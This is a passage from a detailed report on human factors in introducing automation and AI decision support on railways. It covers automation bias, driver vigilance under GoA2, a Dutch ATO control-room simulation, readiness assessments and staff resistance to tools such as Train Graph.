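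Wrong suggestions slowed students down even when they still answered correctly. Students were generally no more efficient with correct suggestions than when working alone, and they were significantly slower with the unreliable figure than with no help. Rejecting bad advice therefore takes extra time, and a railway would miss this delay if it counted only the cases in which staff followed the advice.

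The study probably understates errors of commission. Zhang and colleagues excluded four students, a ninth of the original group, who gave the right answer less than half the time when the more reliable figure was wrong about a difficult shape. They took this to mean that the students were not engaging with the task. But students who relied heavily on a figure that was usually right would also have scored poorly in these cases. The analysis may therefore have left out the people most affected by automation bias.

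Judging shapes is also very different from dispatching trains, and the suggestions came from a program with a fixed error rate, not a machine-learning model. An AI tool's errors may cluster in unusual situations, where staff are also least able to judge the advice. Research on professionals is more relevant to railways, even when it is older. Zhang and colleagues cite Metzger and Parasuraman's study of air traffic controllers as a case in which people with a poor automated aid performed worse than people without one. This supports the review's conclusion that expertise does not offer complete protection.

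Besides relying on a tool too much, people can lose accuracy by rejecting its good advice. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Rieger and Manzey in which people working with automation under time pressure did worse than the automation would have done alone. A railway that tells staff to question everything after they accept one wrong recommendation may end up with more errors overall.

### How much checking is enough?

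Calling people complacent blames them as well as describing their behaviour, and researchers disagree about when this is fair. Some infer complacency only when a person has missed a failure. Merritt and colleagues call this somewhat circular, because it defines the behaviour partly by its assumed result. Critics such as the psychologist Neville Moray have argued that researchers should first work out how often a person ought to check, then compare this with how often they did. Checking less can be sensible when a tool rarely fails and other work is waiting.

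A simple calculation shows what such a standard involves. A check is worthwhile if

*chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × cost of the error > cost of the check*

Suppose one in 200 of the recommendations a dispatcher receives is badly wrong and would cause 60 minutes of extra delay across all trains. Checking by hand catches four out of five of these errors, but each check delays trains by half a minute in total. On average, a check prevents 1/200 × 0.8 × 60 = 0.24 minutes of delay and adds 0.5 minutes. If delay is all that matters, the dispatcher should not check every recommendation. Checking them all would reduce total delay only if more than one in 96 were badly wrong.

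Checking only the recommendations most likely to be wrong can work better than treating them all according to the average. Suppose 4% of recommendations involve a recent track closure that is missing from the tool's data, and one in ten of those is wrong. Checking one of these saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes, nearly ten times as long as the check takes. These recommendations contain four-fifths of all the errors. Only about one in 960 of the others is wrong, so checking one saves an average of 0.05 minutes, less than the check takes. The dispatcher should therefore check every recommendation that involves a recent closure and accept the rest.

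Even a dispatcher who always follows this rule will accept a wrong recommendation unchecked about once every ten shifts. An investigator who looked only at that recommendation might call the dispatcher complacent. To judge fairly, the investigator would also need to know how many similar recommendations had been right, what else the dispatcher was doing and whether anything suggested this case was different.

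The result changes when an error can kill someone. Suppose a tool fails to report a person on the track once in 100,000 cases, and a ten-second look at the camera image always reveals the person. Finding one such error would take about 278 hours of checking, or roughly seven weeks of one employee's work. Most railways would consider that well worth doing to prevent a death. But the calculation assumes that the employee looks as carefully at the last image as at the first, and people are bad at searching for things that almost never appear.

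A standard for checking a tool's output should therefore depend on both the consequences of an error and how much checking a person can sustain. If the consequences justify a check that nobody can perform reliably for hours, telling staff to be more careful will not make them able to do it. The railway needs another safeguard or a different division of the work. How much checking is appropriate also depends on the tool's error rate, which users of a new tool do not yet know.

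### What researchers have measured in train drivers

A driver under GoA2 has much the same problem, watching the track and instruments for something that seldom happens. *Types, Risk Factors, Consequences, and Detection Methods of Train Driver Fatigue*, a review, distinguishes active fatigue, which comes from too much work, from passive fatigue, which comes from having too little to do for a long time. It notes that earlier research found the workload of ordinary driving too low in places, and GoA2 reduces it further. This makes a loss of vigilance plausible, but measurements support it less consistently than the theory does.

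*Effects of Supervisory Train Control Technology on Operator Attention* (Marinakos, Sheridan and Multer, 2005) reports one of the oldest experiments, and one of the more detailed. It used a simulator in the United States to compare three ways of controlling a high-speed train. In manual mode, participants controlled the speed themselves. In partial mode, they set a speed for the system to hold, as with cruise control, but braked by hand. In full mode, which is closest to GoA2, the system obeyed signals and speed limits by itself. The analysis covered 12 people, mostly students, who each made one 45-minute trip in every mode.

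On average, each trip included a motor failure and an overheating bearing, which participants had to notice on their instruments. There were 27 such failures in each mode.

| Mode | Failures noticed (out of 27) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Full automatic speed control | 22 | 6 |
| Partial automatic speed control | 18 | 3 |
| Manual driving | 21 | 2 |

The differences in detection were not statistically significant. Participants using full automation may have noticed slightly more failures because they had time to watch the instruments, but they also gave more false alarms. Across all three modes, detections fell from 22 in the first 15 minutes to 19 in the last 15, and false alarms fell from five to none. Participants became less willing to report a failure, which fits how rarely failures occurred, but they did not become clearly worse at telling failures from normal readings.

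The result was different when a car broke down on a level crossing and participants had to stop the train. They stopped farther from the car when driving manually than in either automated mode. Marinakos and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the car just as early under automation, but needed time to check the train's speed before deciding how hard to brake. Participants using full automation did know less about their speed when the researchers paused the simulation and asked. A fully awake driver may therefore still react late, because the automation has taken over the task that kept them informed.

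This result is only suggestive. The differences in stopping distance reach the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test, which assumes that automation could only make things worse. The experiment also did not test whether people notice when the automation itself goes wrong, which is the central question in research on complacency. The failures that participants had to notice were in the motors and bearings, not in the automatic speed control.

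Much of the research on professional drivers comes from the German Aerospace Center, and its results differ. Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann (*Countering Train Driver Fatigue in Automatic Train Operation*, 2017) observed 26 train drivers in a simulator for two hours. Fatigue increased over time on physical measures and in the drivers' own ratings, but automation made no detectable difference.

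Brandenburger, Naumann and Jipp (2019), in *Task-induced fatigue when implementing high grades of railway automation*, did find a difference between grades of automation. Thirty-two professional drivers worked for two hours and rated their sleepiness before and after. Those at an intermediate grade reported more fatigue than those at a high grade, who monitored trains from a control centre and drove them remotely when the system prompted them to. The remote operators also reported a higher workload. This suggests that watching from the cab is more tiring than remote operation with some active work, but it does not establish that watching is more tiring than driving.

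*Remote Control of Automation* (Brandenburger, 2021) is a dissertation based on several laboratory studies of professional drivers. In these studies, intermediate automation worsened workload, fatigue and the handling of failures when the work also became more monotonous. If monotony is the main cause, the effect of GoA2 will depend on the route and the driver's other duties. A suburban train that stops every two minutes may keep its driver busier than a freight train on a long, empty line. This could also help explain why automation had no visible effect in 2017.

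Summaries of this research can sound more certain than the studies. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich (2024), in *Automation in Railway*, state that pure monitoring leads to monotony and fatigue, but the 2017 experiment they cite in support found no effect of automation on fatigue. They recommend alternating automated and manual driving during a shift, which is a reasonable precaution, particularly as it also keeps drivers in practice. They also describe eye-tracking research in which drivers using the European Train Control System watched the cab display almost continuously and only glanced at the track. Signalling information shown in the cab can therefore draw drivers' eyes away from the line even before driving is automated.

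An article by Brandenburger, published by the European Union's railway agency (ERA, 2022), has a graph of how workload, fatigue and performance change with the grade of automation (GoA). The graph mixes observed effects with hypothesised ones and has no precise scores. The article describes reactions at GoA3 and GoA4 only as "supposedly quicker" than at GoA2, so a railway should not use it to estimate how many extra seconds a GoA2 driver needs to respond.

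More recently, *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers* (Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues, 2025) measured reactions directly in 14 professional drivers during three automated drives in a simulator. Their only driving tasks were to operate the dead man's handle, a control that shows the driver is still responsive, and to sound the horn when they saw an object on the track. During the second drive, they also did a demanding 55-minute memory task meant to tire them.

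In the third drive, the drivers reacted more slowly and missed more reminders to operate the handle than in the first. Neither change was statistically significant, although Bosch and colleagues classed the increase in missed reminders as a large effect. With only 14 drivers, the study could easily have failed to detect a real change. The experiment was designed to find sensors that detect fatigue, and it can't show whether GoA2 itself makes drivers tired or slow, because the drivers never drove manually and were given a memory task to cause fatigue. The only significant change was in heart rate variability, and the paper is inconsistent about it. It predicts an increase, reports a decrease and then describes all the changes as in the expected direction.

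Research on cars compares supervision with driving more directly. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, participants took a five-minute reaction test after driving manually and after supervising a self-driving car, and 72% were slower after supervising. In one of two studies without music, the average reaction time rose from 273 to 294 milliseconds, a statistically significant difference. In the other, which analysed only nine people, it rose from 302 to 318 milliseconds, which could be due to chance.

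A delay of 20 milliseconds matters little by itself, because a train travelling at 160 km/h covers less than a metre in that time. The larger danger is that a sleepy driver does not respond for several seconds, and an average can hide such lapses. The participants took the test after the drive, so the figures do not measure how long they would have needed to take control of the car.

### What the Swedish task analysis predicts

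*ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of risks. For the Swedish part, researchers listed the tasks of drivers of a passenger train on the Iron Ore Line at GoA1, observed them at work and used earlier literature to predict how each task would change at GoA2. The researchers expect drivers to make fewer decisions but to have more responsibility for the rare ones that affect safety.

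The analysis identifies several moments when this could go wrong. If a train enters a zone where ATO may not operate, the driver has to take over or the emergency brakes will apply automatically. A confusing display could leave the driver unsure whether the train is in automatic or manual mode. Drivers might be reluctant to let ATO drive if they trust it too little, or take control too late if they trust it too much. The analysis also lists boredom, complacency, loss of skill and slower reactions.

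The researchers predicted these effects but did not measure any of them on a GoA2 train. The report's summary presents drivers' greater exposure to boredom and fatigue as a finding, but the chapter calls the risks anticipated and recommends checking them through expert workshops or field observations. Several of the chapter's statements about fatigue and reaction time come from the same literature as the experiments above, so treating the analysis as further confirmation would partly count the same evidence twice. The analysis is more useful as a list of situations to test in a simulator.

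The Dutch simulation of GoA2 in the same report doesn't fill this gap, because it measured drivers' workload but not their vigilance or reaction time. On a seven-point scale, their average workload was 3.3 without ATO and 3.0 with it when trains were late, and 3.0 without ATO and 3.2 with it during larger disruptions. Each average came from only three to six drivers. Afterwards, drivers named boredom and reduced attention as risks of GoA2. The researchers couldn't simulate an emergency, when a driver's loss of attention would have mattered most, because of technical limits.

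### The Bad Aibling collision

Two passenger trains collided head-on near Bad Aibling in Bavaria on 9 February 2016, killing 12 people. *Trust in the Automatic Train Supervision System* attributes the accident to a dispatcher's error and over-reliance on the signalling's safety redundancy, and cites it as a warning against excessive trust in automation. The paper mentions the collision only as background, and its survey of Chinese dispatchers provides no evidence about the cause.

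The German court case points to a different explanation. In December 2016, the regional court in Traunstein convicted the signaller of negligent homicide. The signaller had been playing a game on a mobile phone on duty and mistook where the two trains were supposed to pass. The signalling equipment prevented a normal route for one train because the other was already using the single track. The signaller then used a special signal, intended for situations such as equipment faults, which allowed the train to pass a red signal.

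At Bad Aibling, the signaller overrode equipment that was working correctly. This is closer to the opposite of over-reliance, in which a person dismisses a correct restriction as a fault. It was not an error of omission caused by a missing alert or an error of commission caused by wrong advice. Years of dependable signalling had arguably made it feel safe to play a game at work, but people also get distracted around unreliable equipment, and the override removed the protection that the signaller was supposedly relying on. If a railway concluded from Bad Aibling that signallers should trust their equipment less, it might encourage the kind of override that caused the collision.

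## Judging whether the organisation is ready

A tool that works well on one railway can fail on another because staff have no time to learn it, track data arrives late, or the operating rules assume that people do the job by hand. Managers can find many of these problems before the tool goes live if they look for evidence that the organisation is ready instead of relying on the supplier's demonstration.

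### Willingness, confidence and resources

*A theory of organizational readiness for change* (Weiner, 2009) defines readiness as a state of mind that people in an organisation share. It consists of *change commitment*, their resolve to make the change, and *change efficacy*, their belief that together they can do it. The theory comes from health care, where a new records system may require doctors, nurses and administrators to change their work at the same time. Railways have a similar problem, because a dispatcher gains little from a better train order if the signaller keeps setting routes for the old one.

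People may commit to a change because they want it, because they have little choice or because they feel obliged. Weiner considers the first motive the strongest. People's confidence that they can make the change depends on whether they know what it will take, have the resources and can manage it in their present situation. A control centre might have a budget and a training plan but still be unable to cope because a new timetable starts in the same month.

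Readiness is specific to each change, so a control centre that adopted electronic logbooks easily may not be ready for a tool that recommends train orders. Readiness also depends on agreement among staff, and Weiner treats differences between groups as a sign that it is low. If the day shift is keen and the night shift is doubtful, a favourable average across both is a poor guide to how the night shift will respond.

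In Weiner's theory, procedures, staffing and equipment matter because they affect people's confidence. Weiner acknowledges that people can overestimate what they are able to do, so a railway should also check these resources directly. *A practical implementation science heuristic* expands the model by dividing readiness into motivation, general capacity and capacity specific to the innovation. For a dispatching tool, specific capacity would include written procedures, staff time for training, reliable data and someone to call when the tool goes wrong.

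The evidence for these ideas is weaker than their popularity suggests. Weiner repeats an estimate that half of all failed large-scale changes fail because the organisation was not ready enough, but warns that most instruments then available for measuring readiness had little evidence of reliability or validity. A willing and well-prepared control centre will still gain nothing if the tool gives bad advice.

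### Human readiness levels

Organisational readiness concerns the people who will receive a tool, whereas human readiness levels rate the tool itself by how far its developers have shown that the intended users can work with it. The scale, which became an American standard in 2021, has nine levels that match the older technology readiness levels. The table below simplifies the descriptions in Europe's Rail's *TMS and ATOC DAS Timetable Test Simulation* (2026).

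| Level | Technology | Human use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Basic principles of how people behave and perform |
| 2 | Concept for an application | Concepts and guidelines centred on the user |
| 3 | Proof of concept | Requirements for what users need |
| 4 | Validation in a laboratory | Tests of single tasks and comparison of designs |
| 5 | Validation in a relevant environment | Prototype tests in simulations of part of the job |
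| 6 | Demonstration in a relevant environment | Demonstration of the mature design in a realistic simulator or at work |
| 7 | Prototype in an operational environment | Tests with representative users in an operational environment |
| 8 | Complete and qualified system | Approval of the complete system with representative users |
| 9 | Success in actual operation | Successful use, with continued monitoring of people and system |

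Handley, See and Savage-Knepshield, in *Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design*, explain how projects apply the scale. A specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, answers a set of questions, estimates the level and gives reasons. Engineers rate the technology separately, and managers see both ratings whenever they decide whether to continue the project.

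Combining the ratings would hide a lag in human readiness, which the human scale is meant to reveal. A project with technology at level 8 and human readiness at level 3 has the same average as one at levels 6 and 5, but is at much greater risk. Handley and colleagues treat a five-level lag in human readiness as a sign of increased risk unless the project spends more money and labour on it. According to Europe's Rail, the risks and potential repair costs grow as the technology gets further ahead. Up to level 6, research on users can run one level ahead of the technology, early enough to influence the next design choices.

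The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022) describes US Army technology that was not ready for human use. Its developers had not fully analysed the users' tasks, key functions were hard to use, and no requirement covered whether a person could carry it. Equipment can meet its specification and still have these problems if the specification leaves out the user.

A high human readiness level means that a tool's design suits its intended users, but the staff of a particular control centre may still not be ready to use it. The rating may also stop being valid. Handley and colleagues note that human readiness can lag when people apply an existing technology in a new context, such as a metro tool on a line with freight trains. *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) applies the scale to systems that make heavy use of AI. It would be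 sensible to review a machine-learning tool's rating after every major update.

Europe's Rail used the scale to review ATO for Dutch drivers. After test drives in 2020 and simulator research in 2022, it listed a loss of vigilance after ten minutes of automated driving. At level 4, it therefore considered the current design suitable for no more than ten minutes at a time. It also stated, as a baseline, that ATO must not brake later or harder than a driver would, because a driver who noticed that ATO had failed to brake might otherwise have too little time to stop the train. Other research on drivers' vigilance has had mixed results, so ten minutes is better treated as a cautious limit for further tests than as an established limit of human attention.

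Aoun, Sehic and colleagues (2026), in *Best practices report from mainline capacity assessment*, expect GoA2 to allow faster journeys and shorter gaps between trains, partly because ATO may brake harder than a driver would. That braking style has not yet passed the tests with drivers, so a railway that looked only at the technology rating could count on the extra capacity too early.

### The Dutch simulation of GoA2

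Dutch control staff had much less experience of ATO than the drivers. The Dutch simulation of GoA2, held at ProRail's centre in Utrecht, was the country's first to examine how automated trains affect control room work. It covered the line from Hoofddorp to Weesp, including Schiphol Airport station. Lo, Kusumastuti and colleagues describe it in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, which also contains the Swedish task analysis.

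Twenty-six people took part in seven simulation days: seven drivers, 13 traffic controllers and six network controllers. Dutch traffic controllers set routes, manage incidents and talk to drivers, so their job resembles a signaller's. Network controllers reroute, replan and cancel trains across several traffic controllers' areas, which is closer to dispatching. A simulation expert stood in when a team was missing control staff.

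Each team completed four sessions in a day. In the morning, they worked without ATO, first with several trains running six to ten minutes late and then with a larger disruption, in which police held a train at Schiphol and a set of points failed at Diemen Zuid. After lunch and some short training, they repeated both scenarios with every train running at GoA2. Participants rated their workload from 1 to 7 after each session.

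| Control staff | Late trains, without ATO | Late trains, GoA2 | Disruption, without ATO | Disruption, GoA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

For the two groups together, workload was significantly higher with GoA2 across both scenarios. The increase was also significant for late trains alone, but not for the disruption alone. Some of these averages come from very few answers, because two of the sessions had only four network controllers.

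Participants also rated five statements about trust in automation before the first session and after the last. The mean score fell from 3.5 to 3.2 out of 5, which Aoun and colleagues report as a fall in the total from 17.5 to 15.9 out of 25. The fall only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and the two groups of respondents were not identical because some people answered only once.

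The control staff did not find the integration acceptable for operational use. They had to perform more actions and wanted more help with planning conflicts. They saw possible benefits, such as trains that reliably try to make up delays and more accurate arrival forecasts. Five of the seven drivers accepted that ATO might have to become compulsory, at least in some areas, but some drivers might leave the profession if they had to use it all the time.

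Lo and colleagues attribute the control staff's difficulties mainly to a mismatch between the software and the way Dutch railways divide the work. When a passenger train runs seven minutes late today, a traffic controller changes the time at which its route will be set. The planned times don't change, and passengers see them with the delay added. But an automated train follows the planned times, so someone has to change them when they become unrealistic. In the traffic management system, that task falls to the network controller, who therefore has to deal with delays that traffic controllers used to handle.

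The change also affects other people's work. Passenger information has to follow planned times that now change during the day. Dutch control staff plan in minutes, while ATO drives trains to the second. Managers could have the software adapted to existing Dutch jobs or redefine the jobs to suit the European system. More training on the prototype would not settle that choice, because staff cannot learn a division of work that nobody has agreed.

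Lo and colleagues put the technology at readiness level 5. They put the human readiness of control staff at about 3, which they call an educated guess, because these staff had not taken part in earlier tests. They advise against basing a business case on the results. More accurate projections would need data from technology at level 7, and confirming them would require technology at level 8.

The design of the simulation makes it hard to know how much of the change in workload and trust was due to automation. The GoA2 sessions always came second and repeated scenarios that participants already knew. Participants in all three jobs tended to agree that this made the GoA2 sessions easier, so practice may have hidden part of the increase in workload. But they were also working with new functions after only a short introduction, and may have been tired by the afternoon. Europe's Rail itself advises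 training participants thoroughly before such experiments and controlling for order effects, which could have been done here by having half the teams start with GoA2.

Another serious limitation is that the traffic management system neither detected conflicts nor suggested solutions. Network controllers had more replanning to do, and did it without the help that a finished system should provide. Aoun and colleagues describe separate technical tests in which a program resolved some conflicts between automated trains and referred others to control staff. A simulation that included such a program might show a smaller increase in workload, or none. The results are therefore evidence against introducing this version, but they do not show that GoA2 must increase the workload of control staff.

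The researchers did not analyse performance because technical problems sometimes interrupted the sessions, so it is unclear whether a higher workload came with better or worse punctuality. Only five of the 13 traffic controllers and none of the network controllers already knew the area, and the drivers were all test drivers with earlier experience of ATO. Still, these weaknesses cast more doubt on the scores than on the mismatch in procedures, which follows from how the software and the Dutch jobs are organised.

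### What 14 papers and 22 staff emphasised

Lo and colleagues also reviewed research on how transport organisations introduce automation and digital systems. They selected 14 papers from 130 search results. Five were about rail, and most of the others were about shipping or aviation. The reviewers classed only six of the 14 as mainly empirical.

Half of the papers named complex, uncertain or degraded systems as a barrier. Four named poor adoption. Lack of training, poor coordination, isolated departments and disagreement between stakeholders appeared in three papers each. Six papers reported that involving stakeholders helped, and five reported that using existing support units helped, such as central channels for spreading information.

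The reviewers' figures do not establish their conclusion that fragmented organisations and poor preparation are greater obstacles than technical limitations. The most common barrier concerned the systems themselves, even though the reviewers had excluded papers that focused on developing technology, which were probably the most likely to describe technical problems. The number of papers that mention a barrier also does not measure how much damage it does, and one of the barriers, poor adoption, arguably describes failure rather than causes it.

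During the simulation days, staff received a list of 15 factors that might affect the transition to ATO and ranked the ten they considered most important. The analysis used answers from 22 people: 17 control staff and five drivers. All 22 included a system that works well in their top ten. User involvement in development and sufficient training each appeared in 21 rankings.

The order of these three factors depends on the calculation. Lo and colleagues define the overall score as

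*share of people who chose the factor × (16 − its average rank)*

User involvement had an average rank of 2.5, which gives a score of about 12.9 (21/22 × 13.5). A working system had an average rank of 4.1 and scores 11.9, while training had an average rank of 3.6 and scores about 11.8. However, a working system is first in the published ranking and user involvement is second. The safest reading is that staff valued all three highly, and a railway should not treat one as a substitute for another.

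The five drivers ranked a different factor first, how quickly the country introduces the European signalling system that ATO builds on. Unlike the control staff, they also put the risk of losing skills among their top five factors. The control staff's answers may not fully reflect their own needs, because the description of the questionnaire refers to the transition from the drivers' perspective. Everyone answered during days spent with an unfinished prototype, which may have made a working system seem especially important.

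Lo and colleagues derived eight guidelines from the review and the simulation. Besides involving users, they recommend completing training before deployment, giving middle managers clear responsibility for coordinating departments, and testing with users how the system behaves when part of it fails. They also recommend developing the technology, the organisation and the users' roles in parallel. This advice fits the problems in the Dutch simulation, but nobody has yet shown that railways following all eight guidelines do better.

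### Seven British principles

Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) has written principles specifically for AI. Its head of human factors, Leach (2026), in *Optimising human/AI performance by integrating human factors*, argues that AI is less predictable than conventional automation. Leach, McCulloch and Arnes (2025), in *Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence*, set out seven principles:

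1. *User empowerment* means that AI complements people's strengths and compensates for their limitations, for example by helping with decisions and workload.
2. *Ongoing capability development* means that staff remain competent as the AI changes, and do not become passive or too dependent on it.
3. *Collaborative human-AI teamwork* means that people and AI work as partners, with the AI as an active member of the team.
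4. *Transparency and explainability* mean that users understand the AI well enough to work with it and intervene when necessary.
5. *Calibrated trust* means that users rely on the AI neither too much nor too little.
6. *Ethical awareness* means that the AI's behaviour fits social and cultural norms, and that the railway looks for bias in its training data and decisions.
7. *Proactive organisational readiness* means that the railway prepares both its organisation and its people before introducing AI.

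Leach and colleagues reviewed 187 papers, focusing on cars, health care and aviation, where AI was more established than on British railways. They wrote a draft of the principles and refined it through interviews with experts in AI, rail and human factors from Britain and elsewhere in Europe. The final version was also validated internally. They describe the principles as an initial contribution that still has to be applied to practical cases in the rail industry.

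A project team can use the list to check for subjects it has overlooked, but would have to decide for itself what is enough to meet each principle. A tool could meet one principle in a way that undermines another. For instance, if a railway presents software as an active teammate, dispatchers may expect it to notice gaps in its own data as a colleague would, and trust it too much. The Dutch simulation would have raised concerns under at least two of the principles, because the software increased the workload of control staff and the organisation had not decided who would replan late trains.

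### A worked assessment

Suppose a control centre has 40 staff in four shifts of ten and wants to introduce a tool that recommends train orders. Dispatchers will accept or reject the recommendations, and signallers will set the routes.

Management scores seven items from 0 to 2. An item gets 2 points if the centre has all the required evidence, and 1 if there is a limited gap that a named person is due to close by a set date. It gets 0 if the evidence is missing or shows a serious problem. For human readiness, a serious problem means that any role is at least two levels behind the technology. These thresholds are illustrative. A real centre should set its own before collecting the evidence, so that nobody is tempted to lower them afterwards.

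| Item | Evidence required for 2 points | What the centre finds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness | Anonymous survey in which every shift averages at least 3.5 out of 5 | Averages from 3.6 to 4.1 | 2 |
| Confidence | Same survey and threshold | 4.2 on two shifts and 2.4 on the other two | 1 |
| Procedures | Written steps for normal running, disruption and tool failure, after joint trials by dispatchers and signallers | No rule for who changes the plan if a signaller cannot carry out a recommendation that the dispatcher has accepted | 0 |
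| Staff time | Roster that releases everyone for training and keeps every desk staffed | Complete roster, with cover for sickness | 2 |
| Data | At least 98% of track closures correct in the tool before they affect a train, over four weeks | 198 of 200 closures correct and on time | 2 |
| Support | Named contact on every shift and a successful night-time test call to the supplier | Contacts in place and an answer within six minutes | 2 |
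| Human readiness | Specialist's rating for each role, at least equal to the technology's | Technology 6, dispatchers 6, signallers 5 | 1 |

Two shifts are confident and two are doubtful, so the centre's average confidence score of 3.3 is not a sign of mild doubt everywhere. Management should ask the doubtful shifts what they expect to go wrong before planning a general information campaign. Those shifts may have had less contact with the tool, or they may know about a problem that the others have missed.

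The total is 10 out of 14, or 71%, so the centre could go ahead with a pass mark of 70%. But the zero for procedures should keep the project out of live operation whatever the total, because good data and quick technical support cannot make up for unclear responsibilities. Suppose a dispatcher accepts a recommendation to send a freight train first, but the signaller finds that its route is unavailable. The dispatcher may assume that the signaller will restore the old order, while the signaller waits for a new plan. Interlocking still prevents conflicting routes, but both trains may stand still while the dispatcher and signaller sort it out by phone.

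A zero for data or human readiness should also stop the project. The control staff in the Dutch simulation would score zero for human readiness because their estimated level is 3 and the technology's is 5. The invented centre's signallers are only one level behind the technology, but nobody could tell from their rating that the rule is missing. At level 5, they may have tried the prototype in simulations of part of their job without having to resolve a disagreement with a dispatcher.

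The centre can continue working in a simulator. Dispatchers and signallers should try several recommendations that turn out to be impossible, agree who changes the plan, and repeat the exercise on every shift. Management can then rescore the procedures and any other item the new arrangement affects. For example, if it gives signallers an extra task in the rush hour, the score for staff time may no longer be accurate. If no arrangement works with the staff available, management should abandon the tool or ask the supplier to redesign it.

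The law also requires British railways to assess the safety of such a change using a prescribed method, and RSSB's *Enabling the effective introduction of AI solutions into rail* offers a toolkit for changes that involve AI. Some of the same evidence may be useful to the regulator. ORR's *Human Factors Integration* advises inspectors to look for a plan that covers human factors from design to maintenance, and for equipment that staff can use easily, efficiently and safely. A record of dispatchers and signallers working through a failed recommendation would be directly relevant to whether staff can use the equipment in this way, while the centre's survey and roster would add little.

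## Involving staff and answering resistance

Staff resist decision support for different reasons, and addressing one reason often leaves the others unresolved. More training won't help a dispatcher whose tool gives bad advice, and a dispatcher who expects to lose their job will still worry about that if the advice improves. The examples in this table are invented.

| Reason | Example | What may help |
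|---|---|---|
| Poor advice | The tool warns of conflicts with trains that aren't running | Check warnings against events, then correct the data or software |
| Extra work | Staff enter each track closure twice | Remove the duplicate task or provide more time and equipment |
| Blame | A dispatcher fears an inquiry after rejecting advice | Agree beforehand how investigators will treat a reasoned override |
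| Performance records | Managers could rank staff by how often they override | Limit who sees the records and for what purpose |
| Loss of skilled work | Dispatchers mostly press "accept" | Leave staff real decisions and regular practice |
| Jobs and pay | Signallers expect the railway to merge control centres | Give written guarantees, or say openly what cuts are coming |

People can have several of these reasons at once, and may give the one that is easiest to tell a manager. Complaining about data, for example, is safer than admitting they fear redundancy. A railway therefore needs evidence about the tool as well as conversations with staff.

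### When staff are right

British signalling staff had good reason to ignore a planning tool called Train Graph. The tool draws each train as a line across time and distance, extends the lines into the future and marks where two trains will conflict. Charles (2014) studied it while Network Rail was introducing it, in *Using Cognitive Artefacts to Aid Decision-Making in Railway Signalling Operations*. Charles interviewed and observed 20 people at 11 signal boxes and control centres, and collected 138 questionnaires.

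Most of the people interviewed were shift signalling managers, who oversee the signallers in an area. None of them used Train Graph daily, and only three had opened it more than a few times. All of them said it showed conflicts that did not exist or missed real ones. One cause was that a freight company reserved three possible routes to Tyne Docks but ran only one train a day, so Train Graph could predict conflicts with two trains that would never run. One manager thought 90% of the conflicts were wrong or did not exist. Charles thinks that figure is unlikely, but anyone could check the freight bookings.

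Inaccuracy did not fully explain the distrust. Staff trusted an older system, TRUST, even though it supplied Train Graph with essentially the same data. Charles suggests that people had to search for errors in TRUST, whereas Train Graph displayed them as warnings. Some signal boxes also had too few screens or computers too slow to run the program, and one respondent intended to leave it off until a separate computer arrived.

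Train running controllers, whose job is closer to dispatching, found Train Graph more useful. They cover a longer route and kept Train Graph on screen most of the time to support their own judgement. So the same tool can suit one job and be of little use in another.

The questionnaires also show that early enthusiasm can mislead. New users, who answered straight after training, gave an average of 6.0 out of 7 to the statement that Train Graph's information was more useful than that of existing systems, while existing users gave it 4.1. The gap does not measure how far anyone's opinion fell, because the two groups were different people and only about a quarter of the existing users who received the questionnaire answered it. But a railway that surveyed only staff who had just finished training would have expected far more use than it got.

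Staff can also be wrong to reject a tool early on. One shift signalling manager recalled that everyone thought an earlier live map of train positions was useless when it arrived, but said staff could no longer do without it.

### A later case with AI

Kopp, Weitemeyer and colleagues (2023) built a machine-learning prototype for German public transport control centres, described in *Künstliche Intelligenz zur Entscheidungsunterstützung in Leitstellen des Personennahverkehrs*. The prototype suggests when a dispatcher should turn a vehicle back before the end of its line, a common response to long delays. Unlike Train Graph, it learned from past data, covering two and a half years of journeys and dispatchers' decisions.

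For each early turn it predicted correctly, one version missed 2.5 that dispatchers had ordered and suggested more than 50 that they had not. Another version made only about two false suggestions for every five correct ones, but it missed more than 30 early turns for each one it found. Discussions with transport experts soon showed that the prototype offered no practical benefit yet, and the team did not put it into operation.

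All seven algorithms the team compared were 98 or 99% accurate, but early turns are so rare that a program that never suggested one would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Staff could therefore be right to ignore a tool even if its supplier truthfully advertised 99% accuracy.

The prototype lacked information that dispatchers use, such as what drivers tell them by radio. But its error figures are also flawed, because any disagreement with past decisions was counted as a mistake. Kopp and colleagues point out that dispatchers decide under time pressure and sometimes order a measure late, or not at all, because a more serious incident needs their attention. Some of the 50 false suggestions may have been good advice that a busy dispatcher would have missed, so agreement with past decisions is a poor test of either the tool or the staff.

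### Comparing overrides with what happened

A better test compares each override with what happened afterwards. This is easiest for conflict warnings, because if a dispatcher dismisses one and changes nothing, the railway can see whether the two trains got in each other's way. Rejected recommendations about train order are harder to judge, because nobody sees what would have happened if the dispatcher had followed them. The railway can estimate this by replaying the traffic in a simulator with the trains' actual departure and running times.

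Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations in a month and dispatchers reject 200. According to the replays, helpful rejections save an average of four minutes of delay each, and harmful ones add an average of six.

| Situation | Rejections | Helped | Did harm | Made no difference | Delay saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool included a freight train that wasn't running | 90 | 85 | 5 | 0 | 310 minutes |
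| All other situations | 110 | 35 | 45 | 30 | −130 minutes |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 50 | 30 | 180 minutes |

Overall, the rejections saved 180 minutes, so forcing dispatchers to follow every recommendation would have made delays worse. But all the benefit came from cases in which the tool included a freight train that wasn't running. The railway should correct that data. In the other situations, dispatchers added 130 minutes of delay by rejecting advice. They may have misjudged the traffic or been protecting something the simulator leaves out, such as a passenger connection. The railway has to ask them before it decides whether they need training or the tool needs a new objective.

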